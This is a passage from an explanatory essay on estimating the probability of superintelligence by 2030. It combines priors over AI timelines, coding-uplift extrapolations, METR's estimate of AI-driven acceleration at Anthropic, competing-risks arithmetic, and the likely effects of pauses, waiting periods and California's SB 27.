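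Rivals have made difficult agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan notes that cooperation is easier when there are few parties and they share a large interest, and a pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions. But inspectors who can verify what happens in a data centre might also learn military or commercial secrets, and Gan's monitoring costs don't include this risk.

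Competition seems to discourage long slowdowns much more than short ones. A leading company or country can delay its work by a month without losing its place. A year's delay could use up its whole lead, and a much longer one probably requires an agreement that doesn't exist and ways to check compliance that researchers are still developing.

### Turning a delay into a probability

As with a war, the forecaster needs to estimate the chance that pacing makes developers miss the deadline. Suppose again that the deadline is the end of 2030 and that, without pacing, developers would be equally likely to finish at any time in the four years before it. A six-month delay makes them miss the deadline only if they would otherwise have finished in the last six of those 48 months, a chance of 6/48, or 12.5%. If no delay is longer than four years, the overall chance of a miss is the average delay divided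 by 48 months. The panel's forecast implies an average delay of about eight months, so the chance of a miss is 8/48, or about 17%, and the chance of avoiding one is about 83%.

That figure can't be compared directly with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 estimates of a 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation and a 90% chance of avoiding delay caused by AI itself, because those cover two decades. It can also count delay that is already in the forecast it is supposed to correct. Oscar says that Lifland and colleagues assume no more pacing than in the recent past. Their dates may therefore already include the month of delay that some panellists thought was locked in, and a forecaster who starts from those dates should add only the pacing beyond that month.

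The 83% estimate depends most on the chance of a long delay. Someone who thinks a deal between the United States and China is likely might expect an average delay of 16 months, which would lower the estimate to 67%. Someone who expects the US government to keep refusing and companies to manage only short pauses might expect an average of three months, which would raise it to 94%.

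## Estimating whether it is finished in time

Even the estimate of whether work will be interrupted depends on when it would finish without interruption. A forecaster can estimate that date from the history of other technologies, measurements of how fast AI is improving, or the opinions of people who have studied the matter. The estimates differ widely. A calculation based on past technologies gives general AI about a 3% chance in the next ten years, while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance by the end of 2027.

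### What the record of other technologies implies

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* works out what to expect about AGI from the position of someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded AI research. Since then she has learned only how much effort people were putting into AI, and that they had not yet built AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This is close to TED-AI with a limit on price.

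The method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For such cases, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). This estimate starts far too high. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, by Laplace's rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten.

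Davidson lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the chance in the first year is 1/X, she reasons as though X trials had already taken place and one of them had succeeded (the "virtual success"). Each real failure adds a trial and no success, so after n failed years

P(success next year) = 1 / (X + n)

The chance that the next year fails is therefore (X + n − 1) / (X + n), and the chance that the year after it fails too is (X + n) / (X + n + 1). When she multiplies m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and only (X + n − 1) / (X + n + m − 1) remains. Subtracting that from 1 gives

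P(success within m years) = m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 300, 70 failed years and a deadline ten years away, the result is 10/379, or 2.6%. For the four years to the end of 2030, it is 4/373, or 1.1%.

The number of virtual successes determines how much each year of failure lowers the estimated chance of success. With one virtual success, an annual chance that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 years of failure, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly uses one, which implies that a project with a first-year chance of 1/X has about an even chance of succeeding in its first X years.

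The value of X matters most, and there is little to base it on. Davidson considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society, and favours a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. That range gives a chance of 0.9% to 5.6% over the next ten years.

Davidson's published estimates look forward from the end of 2020 and are now out of date. With X = 300 and each year counted as a trial, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 4%. Two variants instead count a trial as each 1% increase in either the total years researchers have spent on AI or the computing power of the largest training run. Davidson expected both to grow quickly, which meant more trials before the end of 2036 and raised the estimates to 8% and 15% respectively. The central estimate, which combines all three approaches, was 8% by 2036 and 20%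 by 2100. Other assumptions that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

The 8% already includes doubt about feasibility, so it needs adjusting before it can serve as the completion factor. The central estimate starts with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and 65 years of failure raise that weight to about 12%. Dividing 8% by the remaining 0.88 gives roughly 9%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 if people can build it.

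Davidson's method ignores how good AI has become. The person in isolation would not know about AI's mathematical results of 2026, so they would not affect her estimate. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, to get a starting estimate that other evidence could then raise or lower. Epoch AI notes that Davidson acknowledged this made the near-term estimates too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Today's systems are much more capable, so the omission now probably makes the estimates too low.

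The size of the correction depends on how surprising the present would be if AGI were still far off. A probability of 2.6% means odds of 1 to 37, so to reach 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it will take longer. A ratio that large seems defensible, because in most possible histories where AGI is a century away, machines aren't proving famous theorems and doing much of the work at AI companies. But she can't justify that ratio by multiplying a separate one for every new benchmark record, because the records mostly have the same causes.

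### Turning coding speed into a date

The AI Futures Model relies on the kind of evidence that Davidson's method leaves out. It tracks "effective compute", which combines training computing power with software improvements. A company doubles its effective compute if it trains with twice the computing power, or if it finds an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and then how soon a leading company will have it.

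The original model used METR's "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his guess from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

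Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

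All three inputs are open to dispute. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year.

The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthen this to about three and a half months because the model in the later survey was unusually good, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower. Employees may well exaggerate the uplift, but this doesn't change the doubling time if they inflate the excess by the same factor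 in each survey. A bigger worry is that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean.

The forecasters also extrapolate revenue, reasoning that customers pay more for more capable AI. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which he finds somewhat reassuring. The agreement should reassure him only a little, because all three methods use the same model of effective compute, and Lifland and colleagues admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

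Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder still differ widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, but someone still has to choose good ones. The next stage of the model estimates how long AI takes to match the research taste of the best human researcher, at which point it becomes a SAR. This takes longer if AI's taste lags well behind its coding, or if the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its AI can write.

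Once AI does all the research, the result depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months when each takes 70% as long as the last, but almost nine years when each takes 20% longer. In the December 2025 version of the model, each doubling took longer than the last in the central case, but less time in 38% of the simulations. These figures count only improvements in research taste, and more computing power would shorten the nine years.

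To get probabilities, the forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges they find plausible, and count how many runs reach each milestone by each date. They then adjust the results using their own judgement. Lifland, for example, forecasts faster progress after the Automated Coder milestone than the model does, because the model does not cover AI that designs and makes chips.

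The least reliable part of a superintelligence forecast is the step from AI research to everything else, which the AI Futures Project itself calls very rough and Tadepalli doubts. However, the forecasts have become easier to use as a completion factor. Until August, the forecasters had not agreed whether to allow for government intervention. Since then, the AI Futures Project has forecast progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, so a reader can account for the odds of a slowdown separately.

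### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again, mostly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

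METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Using that guess, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate, or roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this last figure is lower possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'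 are. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to learn.

Part of the rise may have been a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, that later rate would be the better one to extrapolate for a forecast of 2027, because Anthropic can keep up a faster pace but would need another leap like Mythos to repeat the jump.

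Even so, to double a company's overall progress, AI must speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power and better algorithms each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of that factor, so the work must go nine times as fast.

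Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, but she is very uncertain about this adjustment. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the current coding uplift at 2.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this into a date for SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
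|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All of the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their range for TED-AI is wide, at 35–65%, because no one knows much about what happens after SAR.

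The February date is the shakiest. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, so the method discards nearly every run and trusts the few that remain. It is also possible that the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR's method was certain to detect a real speed-up of 1.7, but also had a 5% chance of showing one that was not there. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance beforehand should now believe in it with a probability of

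0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 0.45

Someone who had given it a 30% chance should now give it 90%. This may be why informed people reacted so differently to the same report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), was not surprised, because six weeks earlier the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

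Mowshowitz still thinks his fellow forecasters may be overreacting. In the later essay *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence for a slower finish

In October, Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Coding is evidently only part of what limits research.

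The October report may already be out of date, because in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. A forecast of superintelligence also depends on the fastest company, so a lack of progress at DeepMind would not delay superintelligence if Anthropic built it first. The report is more useful as a check on METR's estimate. If two companies with similar tools had such different results, either Anthropic uses AI much better or one of the measurements is wrong.

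Delays to data centres are another reason to expect a later date. If late construction slowed the growth of training compute from 4.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, total progress would slow to 77% of its former speed, and four years of work would take a little over five. But if METR is right that algorithms are now improving three times as fast as they used to, progress would still run at 88% of its speed without the delay. Late data centres would then matter less, at least until researchers ran short of computing power for experiments.

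The AI Futures Project has always expected some slowing of this kind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, so they thought extending the recent trend would give dates that were too early.

### Why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

Experts can weigh evidence that no model includes, but they disagree. Surveys such as Müller and Bostrom's predate the past year's evidence, so comparing two well-informed people who disagree is more useful. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, puts it at roughly 20%.

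Kokotajlo is impressed by how many supposed limits of current methods have turned out not to be limits. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, he took two remaining ones seriously: AI does not keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than they do to learn something new. He was not sure that either would matter, because a scaled-up version of existing AI might automate AI research despite these limits, and the automated researchers could then find ways to overcome them.

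Erdil has long argued that research depends on experiments as well as ideas. Experiments need computing power, which a company can't increase by running more automated researchers. Suppose a project spends three-quarters of its time on work that AI can do and the rest waiting for experiments. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only four times as fast.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without its computing power growing any faster, which rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck. But its pace could have doubled by now even if a bottleneck capped it at four times the original. So Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderately more likely that an explosion will follow.

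The next year or two should provide much better evidence. If Anthropic's pace rises to four and then eight times the historical rate while its computing power grows as before, Erdil's objection will be very hard to defend. If the pace levels off at about three times that rate, Kokotajlo should lower his estimate. But Anthropic redacted the data that would show this.

Neither probability is a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Steady progress at four times the historical rate would not count as an explosion, but it would produce 16 years of progress at the historical rate in the four years to the end of 2030, which might be enough. An explosion could also start in 2028 and end before reaching superintelligence, as happens in some of the AI Futures Project's simulations. Someone who agrees with Erdil therefore should not simply use 20% as the probability of completion.

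### Whether to correct for past underestimates

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has scored past forecasts of AI, and the results suggest that forecasters usually underestimated how fast it would progress. This makes it tempting to move today's forecasts to earlier dates.

Some of the misses were large. In 2020 Cotra estimated that computing power and algorithms would make transformative AI more likely than not by 2050, and a later model by Davidson predicted AGI in 2040. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says that both forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become, but that they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. Over six years, the first rate makes algorithms about five times as efficient and the second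 more than 700 times. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, with newer data, gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Other forecasts have been too early. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, also looked too fast for a while. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised that estimate to 75%.

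That score depended on which measures it included. Second Thoughts objected that it rested largely on benchmarks and data-centre construction, while AI's actual acceleration of research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, which meant the forecast was now too slow.

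Scoring past forecasts before all the milestones have arrived also biases the results toward finding that the predicted dates were too late. Suppose experts predict that ten milestones will each arrive in 2028, but five arrive in 2025 and the other five in 2031. Someone who checks at the end of 2026 can score only the first five forecasts, and finds that each was three years too late. Once the other five milestones arrive in 2031, the average error is zero. A fair scoring has to include milestones that were expected by now but haven't arrived, such as Moravec's, and has to wait for those that aren't due yet.

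A correction also makes sense only for forecasters who have not already made it. In December 2025 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. By August it was January 2030, and by November he thought that even SAR, a higher milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Moving his forecast a few years earlier again because people like him used to predict dates that were too late would correct for the same error twice. His group also moved its dates three to five years later during 2025, so its revisions have gone in both directions. A large correction is reasonable for a survey from 2023. For the November forecasts I see more reason to widen the range than to shift it, but a shift in either direction could be right.

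To get a completion factor for the end of 2030, a forecaster can estimate when SAR will arrive and then how long superintelligence will take to follow. Suppose she gives SAR a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2029. Suppose she also thinks superintelligence has a 35% chance of following within one year of SAR, 55% within two and 65% within three. If she treats each SAR as arriving at the end of its year, the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 is

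0.40 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.405

The chances that superintelligence follows SAR matter as much as the date of SAR. If she shares Tadepalli's doubts and lowers those chances to 10%, 20% and 30%, the probability of completion falls to 17%. If she expects AI researchers to master everything else quickly and raises the chances to 60%, 80% and 90%, the probability of completion rises to 58%.

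## Combining the factors when timing and dependence matter

The chance of completion by the end of 2030 is 40.5% if nothing interrupts the work. Multiplying this by the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without an interruption would give too low an estimate, because it would count interruptions that come after developers have finished.

### Completion and interruption as competing risks

Completion and interruption are competing risks, meaning whichever happens first prevents or postpones the other. Medical researchers often face the same problem, since a patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two quantities. The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which one kind of event happens among people who have not yet had any of the competing events. The cumulative incidence is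 the chance that the event happens by a given time and before any competing event. Forecasters want the cumulative incidence of completion, which depends on the hazards of both completion and interruption.

The simplest case has constant rates. Call the yearly rate of completion λ (lambda) and the yearly rate of permanent interruption μ (mu). If an event has a constant rate λ, the chance that it still hasn't happened after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of finishing within T years then takes three steps:

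1. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(λ+μ)t).
2. The chance that completion then happens in the next short interval, dt, is λ dt.
3. Multiplying these together, and adding up the results for every interval from now to T, gives the chance that completion comes first and comes in time.

In symbols, for a feasible project,

P(finished by T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ e^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = λ/(λ+μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)T))

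Koller and colleagues use the same formula for deaths from a particular disease. A forecast of superintelligence also needs the feasibility factor, F:

P(superintelligence by T) = F × λ/(λ+μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)T))

With F = 0.95, λ = 0.2, μ = 0.05 and a deadline ten years away, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.918, or 70%. The simple method gives 50%, because it multiplies 0.95 by the 61% chance of no interruption in ten years and the 86% chance that undisturbed work finishes in that time. Out of 1,000 futures, superintelligence is impossible in 50, developers finish in 698, an interruption comes first in 174, and the work is still going at the deadline in 78. The simple method leaves out about 200 of the 698 successes because an event that would have interrupted the work happens before the deadline, even though the work is already finished by then.

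The error grows with the deadline:

| Deadline | Ignoring interruptions | Simple product | Competing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 52% | 43% | 48% |
| 10 years | 82% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 years | 93% | 34% | 75% |

The simple product falls from 50% to 34% as the deadline moves from ten years to 20. This can't be right, because a later deadline can't make an event less likely to happen in time. With these rates, the product starts falling once the deadline is more than about eight years away. For a deadline four years away, the error is five percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

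Ignoring interruptions produces the opposite error. Medical researchers often make it when they estimate the risk of one disease as if patients couldn't die of anything else. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of patients who faced competing risks, all from leading clinical journals, and found at least one problem of this general kind in 35.

All of this is consistent with the chain rule, because the three terms in the formula are the three factors as first defined. The second term, 0.8, is the chance that nothing stops the work before it is finished, however long it takes. The third, 0.918, is the chance of finishing within ten years given that nothing stops the work first. It is higher than the 86% for undisturbed work because slow projects are exposed to interruption for longer, so uninterrupted projects tend to be the quick ones. The simple method is wrong because it replaces both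 the second and third terms with other quantities.

Real rates are unlikely to stay constant. AI that speeds up research should raise the rate of completion, and politics can change the rate of interruption. A year-by-year table works however the rates change. The next table follows 1,000 futures in which superintelligence is feasible, using made-up rates of completion and interruption that both rise.

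| Year | Chance of completion | Chance of interruption | Completed | Interrupted | Still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 2% | 50 | 20 | 930 |
| 2028 | 10% | 4% | 93 | 37 | 800 |
| 2029 | 15% | 6% | 120 | 48 | 632 |
| 2030 | 20% | 8% | 126 | 51 | 455 |

Each year's percentages apply only to the futures in which work is still under way at the start of that year. Developers finish in 389 of the 1,000 futures, or 39%, while the simple product gives 34%.

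### Delays that end

The formula treats every interruption as permanent, but most pauses and many wars would only postpone the work. If a delay of length D always begins before the work is finished, developers meet a deadline T only if they would otherwise have finished by T − D. The forecaster can therefore estimate the probability of finishing by T − D without interruption for each possible delay, then average these estimates, weighting each by the probability of that delay.

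The 40.5% forecast came from assumptions that also give a 14% chance of completion by the end of 2028 and 29% by the end of 2029. The middle of 2030 falls halfway between the last two figures, at about 34.8%. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of no deliberate delay, 25% of a six-month delay, 15% of a one-year delay and 10% of a two-year delay. The chance of finishing by the end of 2030 is then

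0.50 × 0.405 + 0.25 × 0.348 + 0.15 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.347

She can then multiply by 94% for feasibility and by the earlier 84% chance that no war, pandemic or economic shock causes a miss. The forecast is 0.94 × 0.347 × 0.84, or about 27%. Multiplying by the 84% is legitimate because that figure accounts only for shocks that would cause a miss. The 27% is still slightly too high, because a pause uses up time that developers might have needed to recover from a war.

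A delay has less effect if it starts late, because developers may already have finished. For a halt with a known start date, the chance of finishing by the deadline is the curve's value at T − D or at the start of the halt, whichever is later. A two-year halt that begins in early 2027 cuts the chance of finishing by the end of 2030 to 14%. If the same halt begins at the end of 2029, the chance is 29%, which is the chance that developers finish before the halt starts. For a permanent halt, D is infinite, and averaging over the possible start dates gives the same result as the competing-risks calculation.

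The length of a pause is also a poor guide to the delay it causes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the transition to much stronger AI, would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Its six-week delay to pretraining would add only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

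In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence itself by about four months, and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model, but they are still modest because the older model researchers use in the meantime is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are broadly consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

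A pause could also delay progress for much longer than the pause itself lasts. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would probably frighten investors and lead to an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. After that, the work would advance only as fast as computer chips improved. The companies' pauses in 2026 were too short to test this. Investors might well tolerate a pause in research if companies could keep selling their existing models, but a ban that also reduced sales would be more likely to drive them away.

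If a winter is possible, the forecaster shouldn't use the average delay. Suppose a one-year pause begins in early 2027 and has a 30% chance of turning into a ten-year winter. The average delay is 3.7 years, and reading the curve 3.7 years before the end of 2030 gives a chance of zero. But there is a 70% chance that the pause lasts only a year, which leaves a 29% chance of meeting the deadline, so the right answer is 0.7 × 0.29, or 20%. The average delay is a good approximation only where the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of delays.

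### Oscar's combined estimate

In December 2026, Oscar used this method to combine the AI Futures Project's forecasts of TED-AI with the Swift Centre panel's forecast of deliberate pacing. The calculation had three steps:

1. For each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, he took the spread of TED-AI arrival dates from the August 2026 runs of the group's model.
2. He shifted each spread to match that forecaster's November median and November probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027.
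3. He added a delay drawn at random from the panel's pooled forecast for pacing of any kind, interpolating between the four lengths of delay that the panel had considered.

The first two steps were necessary because Lifland and colleagues published new headline figures in November, but the full curves were from their August update.

Delays with a median of about four months move the median date for TED-AI by seven to nine months. The shift is larger than the median delay because the arrival date is very uncertain, and a long delay can push an early arrival past the old median. If everyone knew that TED-AI would otherwise arrive on 1 January 2028, the median date would move by only four months. If arrival were equally likely at any time over a long period, it would move by the average delay, about eight months. It moves a little further if arrivals are more concentrated before the median than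 after it.

In Oscar's example, someone who puts the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 at about 80% without pacing might lower it to about 60% with pacing. A rough calculation supports this. If the chance without pacing is 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028, and rises steadily in between, an eight-month delay lowers the 2028 figure by 20 percentage points, to 60%. The size of the drop depends on how fast the chance is rising at that point. If it were rising by only three points a year, the same delay would lower it by two points.

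The calculation covers only deliberate pacing, so a forecaster would still have to consider war and the other shocks. It also relies on the assumption that pacing is equally likely on every timeline, which Oscar doubts.

### When the factors move together

A simple example shows how much such an assumption can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the fast one, completion by the deadline has a probability of 0.9 and non-interruption also has a probability of 0.9. In the slow one, the figures are 0.3 and 0.5. The chance of superintelligence by the deadline, leaving feasibility aside, is

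0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.48

Averaging each factor first gives 0.6 for completion and 0.7 for non-interruption, which multiply to 42%. This is six points too low because developers are less likely to be interrupted in the world where they work faster. If the probabilities of non-interruption were swapped, to 0.5 in the fast world and 0.9 in the slow one, the true answer would be 36%, but the averages would still give 42%.

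The chain rule also gives 48% if the forecaster uses the probability of completion given no interruption. The average probability of no interruption is 0.7. The fast world accounts for 64% of the futures without an interruption, so the probability of completion in those futures is 0.69 instead of 0.6. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.69 gives 0.48. Few people can make that adjustment in their heads, so it is usually easier to describe two or three worlds, multiply the factors within each and average the results.

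Estimates of extinction risk can contain the same mistake. Oscar warns against combining the chance of pacing with separate guesses about the risk with pacing and the risk without it. In worlds where AI is more dangerous, it is also more likely to cause alarming accidents that lead to pacing. Worlds without pacing are therefore somewhat safer than one would guess, so the naive calculation is too pessimistic.

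Data alone can't show how strongly completion and interruption depend on each other. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* uses the example of a cancer patient who dies when the disease returns. Nobody can find out when the treatment would have killed her instead, or test whether the two times are independent. The problem is even worse for AI, because there is only one history to observe.

The competing-risks formula doesn't require independence, because λ and μ describe work that is still under way. A forecaster assumes independence when taking λ from a forecast of a world without interruptions. Koller and colleagues explain that such a world is ambiguous. If a new chemotherapy ended deaths from lung cancer, other causes of death might be unaffected, but if those deaths ended because people had given up smoking, fewer people would die of heart disease as well.

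"No substantial deliberate slowdown" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that AI systems behave so well that nobody wants to slow down, and companies can safely let them do most of the research. It could also mean that governments choose to ignore repeated accidents, and companies lose months repairing the damage. The undisturbed curve could differ between these cases, so a forecaster who relies on it should say which one she means.

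### Which way the dependence runs

Some of the difference between the fast and slow worlds has no political cause, because slow work is exposed to interruption for longer, as in the earlier example of war. With a 5% yearly risk, the chance of avoiding an interruption is about 0.9 over two years and 0.5 over 13. Koller and colleagues describe an imaginary trial in which a treatment halves the death rate from one disease but doesn't affect other causes. In the long run, the share of patients who die of other causes rises from a third to a half, because more of them live long enough to do so. Slower AI progress would raise the chance of an eventual interruption in the same way, even if governments behaved as before.

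A year-by-year calculation already includes this effect. The forecaster should make a further adjustment only if she thinks the yearly risk itself depends on the speed of progress.

AI progress may be too fast for legislation to interrupt. On 8 December 2026 a Californian state senator introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI developers can use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), both limits would begin on 1 April 2027, which is very fast for a law. But Kokotajlo's median date for SAR is May 2027, and his colleagues' medians are later that year. If he is right about the date, the law would have about a month to slow the work before SAR arrived.

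The bill could still matter for superintelligence, because the waiting period would have most of its effect after AI has automated research. Lifland and colleagues think the whole bill might, on very optimistic assumptions, delay superintelligence by a year or so. Its sponsors have not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait, and developers could avoid both by doing their research with smaller models. The bill would not require outsiders to verify companies' figures on computing power until October 2028. Lawmakers could fix these problems in later sessions if the timeline is slow, but they would probably get only one attempt if it is fast.

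Alarm has the opposite effect, because a convincing prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 gives people a reason to stop it, which can make the prediction wrong. When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 in their November post, they also called for a pause or substantial pacing, preferably across the industry and followed by an international agreement. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence without a slowdown at perhaps early 2028 and urges campaigners to aim for a pause or aggressive pacing within six to 12 months. These calls would be less urgent if superintelligence were expected in 2050. Mowshowitz, who thinks the world needs more time, also says the dates will move later if companies or governments limit the pace.

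However, these views come from people who already wanted caution and can't order a halt. Jurkovic considers federal action promising only if there is a major incident within six months, about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Otherwise, he recommends lobbying AI companies and the state of California. That fits what happened in 2026, when companies paused briefly but the president opposed a slowdown.

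The effect of fast progress therefore probably depends on the length of the delay. Companies can pause within days of a frightening result, so alarm may make short pauses more likely on fast timelines. Delays of a year or more usually need a law or a treaty, and slow timelines leave more time for those. The Swift panel's split over government-mandated pacing is only weak evidence for this, because the panel was small and members with short timelines may differ from the others in other ways.

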